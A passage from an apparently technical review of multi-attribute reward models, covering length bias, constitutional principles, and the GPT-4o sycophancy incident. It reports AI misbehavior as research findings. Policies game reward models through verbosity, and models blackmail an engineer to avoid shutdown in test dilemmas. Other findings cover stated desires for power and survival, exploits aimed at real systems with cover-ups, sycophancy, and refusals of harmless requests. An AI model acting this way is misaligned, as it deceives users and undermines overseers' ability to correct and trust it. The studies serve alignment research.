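The right-hand column comes from a model in which Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary preference head and five attribute heads together on the same network. The loss combined a term for comparisons between responses with a term for attribute ratings. On the same-style pairs, the helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads now favored the better response, and the style heads became much steadier.

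Joint training improved both the attribute heads and the preference head. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and HelpSteer2 ratings, it raised the attribute heads' average score from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. In a similar test with the smaller Gemma-2B, the preference head's RewardBench average rose from 64.2 to 71.0, although the attribute heads gained only 2.3 points on RM-Bench.

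Extra data accounts for part of this, since the jointly trained attribute heads benefited from 40,000 preference comparisons. But Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores. The joint model did better than this combination on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, both when used for training and when used to select responses. In the selection test, the combination did worse than a preference model alone.

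Joint training also made the preference score harder to exploit. A policy trained on an ordinary preference score became more complex and verbose, while its helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When a policy was trained on the joint model's preference score, all five attributes rose. These measurements came from the joint model's own heads, which probably biases them in its favor, but GPT-4o also preferred this second policy's answers in 75.7% of comparisons and the first policy's in 23.8%.

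Zhang and colleagues explain the robustness with a theorem. For K attributes with scores r₁ to r_K and a preference score r_pref, there are constants c and ε such that every response satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \;\ge\; c\, r_{\text{pref}} - \varepsilon.$$

When c is positive, a response can't earn a very high preference score while its attributes are poor on average. The proof assumes that the attributes, taken together, are positively related to preference. The benefit is therefore a form of cross-talk, in which evidence about overall quality raises many scores at once. This helps a developer who wants one reliable total, but not one who wants to raise one attribute without changing the others. The theorem also covers only the average, so a single attribute can be low when the preference score is high.

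RM-Bench also has pairs in which the better response is concise and the worse one detailed, and pairs in which the reverse is true. The joint model's verbosity head scored the better response 0.33 higher than the worse one when the better response was concise, and 0.30 lower when it was detailed. Unless the published figures have their signs reversed, the head was scoring concise answers as more verbose, even though the model as a whole had improved.

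### What a head's name guarantees

A head's name identifies the ratings it learned from but not how well it learned them, and heads can differ widely in how far they agree with people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and checked how often each rule's ratings favored the response that people preferred. Rules whose ratings were spread more evenly over the scale agreed with people less often, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset, so they gave such rules less weight when combining the heads. Overall preference is an imperfect test of a single rule, though, because a privacy score could be accurate and still disagree with people who chose a response for some other reason.

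Naming the heads afterwards doesn't avoid the problem. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) derives heads from patterns in preference data, then picks the one among the top 100 that does best on each attribute. With that many candidates, some will match an attribute partly by luck, so a match needs to be checked on new data.

Naming a score does not ensure that it will move independently of the others. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) treats ArmoRM's heads as distinct objectives. It trains policies on pairs of heads and evaluates the results on five, including three not used in training. Gains on those three could be real improvements that the policy wasn't trained for, or they could be cross-talk, since all five heads read the same hidden state. Only a measurement from outside that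 network could distinguish the two.

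## Separating response length from quality, and the limits of disentanglement

ArmoRM subtracted a verbosity score from its other scores after training. A reward model can also learn during training to separate quality from a feature that correlates with it, and researchers have tried this most often with length.

Length is easy to study because a program can count it exactly. A policy can also exploit it easily, by writing more without knowing more. People tend to choose longer answers. In the test set of OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-ranked conversations, the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of pairs. Some of that preference is justified, because longer answers often contain more useful information, but the comparisons don't show how much. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a study of length bias, plotted the scores that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave to 4,000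 answers and found that they rose strongly with length.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments).

### Two heads, one of them discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two linear heads on one shared network. One gives a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training minimizes the sum of three kinds of loss. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the two scores added together, where y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l the other one:

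$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log\sigma\big(r_Q(y_w)+r_L(y_w)-r_Q(y_l)-r_L(y_l)\big).$$

Because only the sum has to predict people's choices, the length head can absorb whatever part of the preference length explains. The second loss pushes it to do so. With n for the number of tokens and ρ for the correlation across a training batch, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_L = |\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_L, n).$$

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head correlates perfectly with length and the quality head doesn't correlate with length at all. The third loss, |W_Q W_Lᵀ|, pushes the two heads' coefficient vectors toward orthogonality. A quality head with all its coefficients at zero would satisfy the last two losses without measuring quality, so the method also normalizes the coefficients.

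The researchers trained the reward model on 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. Reinforcement learning then used only the quality head. These are the results on held-out comparisons:

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one head | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
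| Two heads, no orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, all losses | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But the last two columns, combined with the 66% figure, imply that the ordinary model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the full two-head model in about 73%, compared with 66% for people. The quality head therefore still favored longer answers when it compared two answers to the same prompt.

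The Bradley-Terry loss could explain this, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it. The network can reduce the overall correlation between its scores and length by lowering every score on prompts that usually get long answers. Within each prompt, this changes neither the ranking of answers nor the differences in reward between a policy's own answers.

The policies still improved. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts, and plotted the results against average length because GPT-4 also favors long answers. From 210 tokens upward, policies trained on the quality head scored higher at a given length than policies trained on the ordinary reward, even though the ordinary-reward policies had length penalties, reward clipping and a larger search over settings. Eight college students, comparing policies of similar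 length on 60 prompts, also preferred those trained with ODIN. Average length still varied between runs. Vicuna's answers averaged 220 tokens, and the selected ODIN policies averaged between 230 and 260.

Lamparth and colleagues report mixed results from later attempts to reproduce the gain. In one, on questions answered with web sources, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%, while writing 206 tokens instead of 261. In another, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, so that run may simply have failed.

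### Why unlabeled data can't identify the parts

ODIN takes its vocabulary from research on disentangled representations, most of which uses images. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, from which it can reconstruct the image. The code is disentangled if changing one real factor, such as an object's size, changes only one of the numbers. Many researchers hoped that networks could find such codes without labels.

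Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. They showed that if two or more independent factors z generate the images, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every factor.

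Two independent factors with standard normal distributions show why. Define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

This rotates the plane by 45 degrees and flips one axis. The bell-shaped cloud of points looks the same from every angle, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. A second network that first undoes the transformation will generate the same images with the same probabilities, so no one can tell from the images whether the "true" factors were size and color or two mixtures of them. Almost any other angle also works, so there are infinitely many such mixtures. For factors with other continuous distributions, one can stretch each factor until it is normally distributed, rotate, and then reverse the stretching.

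The theorem leaves open whether real images have some structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings chosen using one dataset and disentanglement measure did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and measure.

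One of their findings resembles the problem with ODIN's correlation loss. These networks produce an average code for each image and then add noise to it. Most of the methods made the noisy codes uncorrelated, but the average codes, which researchers normally use afterwards, generally became more correlated as the regularization got stronger.

### When the factors move together

The theorem assumes independent factors, but real factors are often correlated. Tall people tend to have long feet, and a network that sees only such people may store height and foot length as a single "size". Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that correlation pushes the usual methods toward entangled codes. These methods assume that the numbers in the code are independent. A disentangled model with independent codes would generate tall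 people with tiny feet as often as if height and foot size were unrelated, so it would fit the data worse than an entangled model.

Their study covered 4,260 models. In one dataset of simple 3D scenes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. At the strongest correlation, the entanglement score for size and angle was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs of factors. Without the correlation, the score for size and angle was 0.08.

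A little supervision fixed much of this. Using 100 labeled images to remap the two entangled numbers after training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better still. The pairs weren't labeled with the factor that had changed, but the network often learned a perfectly disentangled code. This worked even though the pairs preserved the correlation, with size varying only within the normal range for a given angle.

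### What this means for reward heads

The impossibility theorem concerns learning without labels, so it doesn't rule out reward heads trained on separate ratings. ODIN needs less supervision than that, since token counts supervise the length head and the quality head captures whatever else predicts people's choices. Chen and colleagues cite the theorem as their reason for assuming supervision on all rewards but one.

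But labels supply the missing information only where they differ. If raters gave every answer the same mark for helpfulness and correctness, swapping the two labels would leave the data unchanged, and no training method could distinguish the two heads. HelpSteer2 is fairly close to this case, since its helpfulness and correctness marks have a correlation of 0.943.

Making the length and quality scores uncorrelated doesn't solve this. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with full labels, a network can't store correlated factors in statistically independent parts of its representation without losing information. Similarly, if true quality has a correlation of ρ with length, a quality score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most √(1−ρ²) with true quality, or 0.8 when ρ = 0.6. The same factor limits isolated gains under the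 covariance law. In the web-question study that re-tested ODIN, two-head training and balancing the data by length each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

The 2021 paper proposes conditional independence instead. For a reward model, this would mean that the score doesn't depend on length among equally good answers. The score may still correlate with length overall, to the extent that longer answers are better. But training a reward model this way requires equally good answers of different lengths, which ordinary preference data doesn't identify.

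### Answers that differ in one respect

Researchers have begun to create such examples. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model rewrites answers so that each pair differs mainly in one quality that should matter. Because the rewriting can also change other features, the method adds pairs labeled as ties. Each tie matches a question with two answers that don't address it, which teaches the reward model not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

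Lamparth and colleagues report that a policy trained with this reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, compared with 52.4% for a policy trained with the uncorrected reward model. Its answers were also about 4% shorter. In a separate test that selected the best of several answers, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single base model.

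Other methods change the network or its scores. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't. Its average reward was nearly flat across answer lengths, though this test used the preferred answers in a fixed dataset. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had the lowest correlation with length of the methods it compared, but that was still 0.468. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line. Lamparth and colleagues report that it gave shorter answers and higher length-controlled win rates in all seven settings tested.

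### Whether the scores stay decorrelated

Few of these studies remeasure the correlation on the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues came closer by re-testing two published corrections on five reward models. A small language model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. One correction, a calibration, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many prompts and subtracts it. The other, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), finds the direction in the network's hidden state that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. The correlations below are average absolute values. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

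| Measure | No correction | Calibration across prompts | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length within prompts, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Correlation with length within prompts, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of selected answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration had cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, so it had worked by the usual test. Within prompts, where responses are selected, the correlation grew slightly. After calibration, four of the five models favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval, but all five favored longer ones on GSM8K. Removing the direction learned within prompts worked much better, although it lowered one reward model's win rate on AlpacaEval to 46.2%, where 50% means no change.

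Training puts more optimization pressure on a score than selecting among 64 answers does. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies on the score of a frozen network at four strengths of length correction. Answers became 35% shorter with no correction, 4% shorter and 13% longer at the two intermediate strengths, and 34% longer with full correction. The correction had weakened the correlation between score and length from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers, but among incorrect ones the correlation had gone from −0.32 to +0.22. A policy can exploit any remaining dependence on length, whether the score favors shorter or longer answers.

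Direct preference optimization shows the same weakness. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Park and colleagues added a length penalty to this kind of training. The answers got shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the policy's implicit reward on its own answers.

### Where the pressure goes next

Developers can control response length. The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards within each group of answers. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on the chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, while average length rose only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. It is harder to see what else changes when a developer suppresses length.

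The covariance law gives a first approximation. Subtracting κ times the length n from the reward changes the effect of a small training step on any other feature m by

$$-\eta\,\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, n).$$

If a policy's longer answers contain more caveats, then a length penalty also removes caveats.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind by training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, using four random seeds per setting. The strongest penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed at about 61%, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Policies trained without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was the cause. The researchers think optimization shifted from length to confidence, which tends to raise reward-model scores. They didn't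 check whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers in these runs, and a rise of 0.04 seems small beside a 15-point loss of accuracy. The 95% interval for the 41% accuracy is also wide, from 29% to 52%.

They also prove that no test on a fixed dataset can rule out such side effects, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. Their proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test dataset with four starting policies that differ only in the covariances among features in their own answers. The correction improves quality for two of the policies and worsens it for the other two, and in each pair it shifts a second unwanted feature for one policy. For 12 of the 30 published methods they surveyed, the papers reported better policies without enough measurements of other features to show that the bias hadn't moved elsewhere.

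## Written rules and constitutional principles as sub-rewards

Developers write rules for qualities that a program can't count the way it counts words, such as threats or bad medical advice. A person or a language model then judges whether an answer follows each rule. Each rule could act as a sub-reward with its own weight, but many designs merge the rules at some point between collecting these judgments and computing the reward.

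### One question per rule: Sparrow

DeepMind's Sparrow was a chat assistant that answered factual questions and could search the web. To train it, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues split "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022).

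Workers had two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make the model break it, and then judged whether it had. Judging one rule per conversation makes a halo effect between rules unlikely, but it also means the ordinary training data can't show which rules the model tends to break together.

Two separately trained models learned from these judgments, both based on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. A preference model scored the overall quality of a reply. A rule model took the conversation and the text of one rule as input, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. This one model could therefore score each of the 23 rules separately.

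Asking about specific rules made the labels more consistent. Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations in which workers tried to make the model break either a specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then checked the conversations against all the rules. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule.

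Separate rule labels also improved the scoring model. A classifier trained on them ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on the same labels merged into "safe" and "unsafe". With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The general rule still helped find gaps, since at least 19 of the conversations that targeted it revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

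The separation ended when the scores became a reward. Apart from small automatic rewards for valid and concise replies, the policy trained on

$$r = \mathrm{norm}(r_{\text{pref}}) + \mathrm{norm}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\Big),$$

where r_i is the score for following rule i, and norm subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. Every rule has the same weight. If the 23 rule scores vary independently and by similar amounts, improving one of them by a standard deviation raises the reward by 1/√23, or about 0.21. The same improvement in the preference score raises it by 1.

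Sparrow could also write eight replies and show the user the best one. It scored each reply by multiplying a rescaled preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores. Suppose a reply scores 1 on 22 rules and 0.01 on the last. The ordinary average is 0.96, but the geometric mean is 0.82, so the same violation lowers the combined rule score about four times as much during selection as in the unnormalized training average.

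### What the rules changed

Training on the preference score alone made people like the replies much more, but it also increased rule violations. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did adding attack prompts to the training data, and doing both reduced them the most. People still clearly preferred the resulting model's replies to the untrained model's. When workers attacked the final system, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations.

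This is a measured cross-effect between general preference and the rules as a group. But the experiment switched the whole rule reward on or off, so it can't show how enforcing one rule affected another.

Sparrow did not improve on five rules, those on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults, probably in part because the team collected less data on them to protect workers from distressing material. Glaese and colleagues also suggest two reasons that involve cross-talk. First, Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical claims and even stereotypes, and the preference model gave higher scores to replies with clear supporting evidence. Second, many of the workers who picked the best replies had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke rules.

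Reinforcement learning also increased one kind of bias. On ambiguous questions about social groups, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. A score of 0 means that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers balance, and 1 means that every such answer is stereotyped. Much of the increase seems to have occurred because the trained model said "I don't know" less often and tended toward the stereotype when it did answer. The rule against stereotypes applies to individual conversations, so a policy can follow it in each one and still show a bias across many answers.

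### Sixteen principles in one score

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with an AI's judgments to avoid the evasive refusals of Anthropic's earlier assistant. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI judge uses one of 16 principles, also chosen at random, to estimate which of two replies is better. The team trained one preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

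The preference model never sees which principle produced a label. Let p_k be the probability that the judge prefers reply A to reply B under principle k. If the preference model can fit the labels perfectly, it learns the average:

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p_k.$$

Suppose 15 principles are irrelevant to the difference between A and B, so each gives A a probability of 0.5, and the one remaining principle gives A a probability of 0.95. The average is 0.528, which gives a score difference of 0.11. Training on the relevant principle alone would give a difference of 2.94. The actual dilution was probably smaller because many of Anthropic's principles were about harm in general and would usually favor the same response.

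To give one principle more weight, a developer has to use it for more of the labels and train the preference model again. Writing several principles about the same value also gives that value more weight. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to choose principles, narrowed 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training, and four of those 15 concern cultural sensitivity. If a developer sampled the 15 equally, cultural sensitivity would determine more than a quarter of the labels.

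In the first stage, the number of principles did not significantly affect the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers. Bai and colleagues thought that using more principles made the answers more varied, and that mixing principles in the second stage made the preference model more robust. They didn't measure the variety, and they judged the robustness informally.

They did measure a cross-effect between harmlessness and helpfulness. Each round of rewriting raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score. All the prompts in this test were attacks, so some of the loss is unavoidable.

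After reinforcement learning, the constitutional models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and they were almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favored the constitutional models because evaluators were instructed to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the human labels predated that instruction.

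Training for too long also made the policy harsh toward users, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to attacks. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated replies, which seemed to help. In effect, they used some principles to offset the side effects of others, without separate weights to adjust the balance.

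### Scores that stay separate for longer

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, describes a method that breaks rules into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, for example that it contains judgmental language criticizing the user's request. A language model checks each proposition. The rules use the propositions to rank replies to a prompt as ideal, less good or unacceptable, and the method fits a weight to each proposition so that the combined score follows the ranking.

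These weights make the reward easier to inspect than a merged preference model, but fitting them has the same problem as fitting ArmoRM's gate. If replies that criticize the user almost always lecture the user too, the fit could put most of the penalty on criticism, and a policy could then learn to lecture without criticizing.

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate score for each broad principle, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. It calculates each score from the answers to evaluation questions written for that principle. After training with this method, a language model that previously had no safety restrictions performed as well as or better than one trained with direct preference optimization. A developer can therefore see how each principle contributed without a loss in overall performance. This result provides little evidence about separate control,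 because a policy can improve on every principle even if no weight changes one principle alone. Testing for separate control would require a cross-effect table.

### When two principles disagree

Long lists of values make conflicts between principles more likely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and it plays a central part in their training. It contains so many aims that two of them will sometimes favor different replies to the same request.

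Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine. One principle favors a full answer with a probability of 0.9, and another favors a referral to a doctor with the same probability. If a developer samples both principles equally and merges the labels, the average is 0.5, so the preference model learns to score both replies equally, even if the developer meant one principle to take priority. The policy's choice then depends on other things, such as the helpfulness data or the starting model's tendencies.

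Sparrow's average has a similar weakness, because a gain on one rule can cancel a loss on another. Sparrow also handled medical questions inconsistently. Training didn't reduce violations of the medical advice rule when people tried to make Sparrow break it, yet in ordinary conversations it sometimes correctly declined to answer medical questions. Raters thought Sparrow should have given web evidence in 7% of the cases where it gave none, and these cases included some of those refusals.

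Rankings such as those in OpenAI's rule-based method let developers resolve a conflict explicitly, for example by ranking general information with a warning as ideal and a bare refusal as less good. But a weighted sum of propositions can't reproduce every such ranking. If an explanation improves a refusal but makes a simple answer worse, a single weight on "contains an explanation" will be wrong in one of the two situations. The developer then needs a proposition for the combination, or different weights for different kinds of request.

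### One general principle against several specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked how much of a long list of principles a single principle could replace. They trained two kinds of preference model at Anthropic, with up to 175 billion parameters. The first kind covered five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and a personal identity, and a tendency to take risks. They generated questions about each trait and wrote four principles for it, and an AI judge compared replies using one of the four. For the second kind, the judge used a principle that roughly meant "do what's best for humanity".

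The researchers then tested which replies the models favored, using multiple-choice questions such as whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the world to serve its own goals. The general principle doesn't mention power or survival, but the model trained on it still penalized statements expressing a desire for either. It was slightly worse at this than the model trained on specific principles. On ordinary harmful content, it did better than a preference model trained on human helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

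Kundu and colleagues also trained a policy with the general preference model. Crowdworkers found it almost as helpful and harmless as a policy trained by the original constitutional method. It was much less likely to state a desire for power, so the broader principle reduced a behavior that the original list of harms had left in place.

Training on specific principles can also affect related traits. The researchers tested the model trained on five traits for others, such as a desire to keep its options open. For many traits, only the larger models could pick the better reply, and this ability appeared rather suddenly as size increased, both in models trained on the five traits and in those trained on the general principle.

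These tests measure what a model says, and Kundu and colleagues don't claim that it has real desires. They also warn that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an AI whose reasoning people can't inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, adds that the judge will interpret "good for humanity" using its training data, which may favor some perspectives in ways that are hard to notice before deployment. So a general principle can affect many traits at once, but the developer has less control over which ones change and in what direction. Specific principles gave finer control over the harms they named.

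### Spillover that developers want

No set of rules or training examples can cover every situation. A developer who trains a model not to blackmail people also wants it not to falsify records, even if no example mentions records. So some off-diagonal entries in a cross-effect table for these behaviors ought to be large.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior in three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

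| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set with more ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting step | – | 19% |

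In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. Training on these conversations still worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests.

The quality of the replies mattered more than their similarity to the tests. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewriting, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the better replies worked because they explained why some actions are better than others. That is plausible, but the rewriting could also have improved the replies in other ways.

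A broader automated audit gave another reason to prefer the advice data. The model trained on it did best overall, while training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on those dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training data than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training of that kind.

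The covariance law can't explain this kind of transfer, because it concerns responses to the same prompt. Transfer between prompts happens because they share the network's parameters, θ. Let J(θ) be the average reward in the situation used for training and J′(θ) the average reward in another. A small training step in the direction of the gradient ∇J changes the second reward by about

$$\Delta J' \approx \eta\,\nabla J' \cdot \nabla J.$$

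The dot product is positive when the two situations require similar changes to the parameters, and zero when they depend on entirely separate parameters. Learning to explain why blackmail is wrong may change parameters that matter in many dilemmas, while copying a character who doesn't blackmail anyone may mostly affect behavior in that one scene. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't completely explain their results, so this explanation remains a guess.

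Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations with users.

### How far the spillover reaches

Even so, unwanted behavior has continued. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, now wants to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The incidents alone don't show whether good behavior failed to carry over from training or something else caused them.

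Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show more direct signs of narrowness. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 still had this gap. Some of the training apparently taught the models about a character called Claude without fully changing how they themselves responded.

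It is also uncertain how well such changes survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs. Its alignment got worse in tests similar to the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, training on documents about aligned AIs gave about the same results as training on documents about misaligned AIs. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so neither result refutes the other. A more demanding test of Anthropic's method would train a model on the constitution documents, then on mathematics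 and coding alone for a long period, and then measure misbehavior again.

Fixes for one kind of failure can transfer well within that kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents separately design training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Testing each of the ten resulting models on the other nine problems would produce a full table of cross-effects, which could show whether training against sycophancy also reduces deception or makes a model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

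## A user-approval reward in a deployed model: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Kutasov and colleagues wanted good behavior to spread beyond the situations in their training data, but unwanted behavior can also spread, including to traits that no sub-reward measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' ratings, and none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

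Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. OpenAI used the word more broadly. Its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, describes replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

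### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The company often tests small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

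Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies, so the new signal probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

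The covariance law suggests how this could happen, but this is an interpretation, because OpenAI published no weights or scores. Suppose that candor, meaning how readily a reply corrects the user, has a covariance of +0.04 with the primary reward and −0.06 with the approval reward. With a primary weight of 1 and no approval reward, candor rises by 0.04 per unit of step size. If the primary weight stays at 1, adding the approval reward at a weight of 0.5 reduces that rise to 0.01, and at a weight of 1 candor falls by 0.02.

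Small effects can also add up across changes that each pass their own test. If the primary reward raises candor by 0.04 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.02, candor still rises with any one change but falls with all three. Rescaling can weaken the primary reward further. Under GRPO's rule, adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same weight and spread reduces the primary reward's push by about 29%, though OpenAI didn't say which algorithm it used.

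Other reward models sometimes favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so an average over all prompts could hide the increase.

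The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone with a misconception may prefer an answer that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts, but the study didn't test the conjecture.

### Release and rollback

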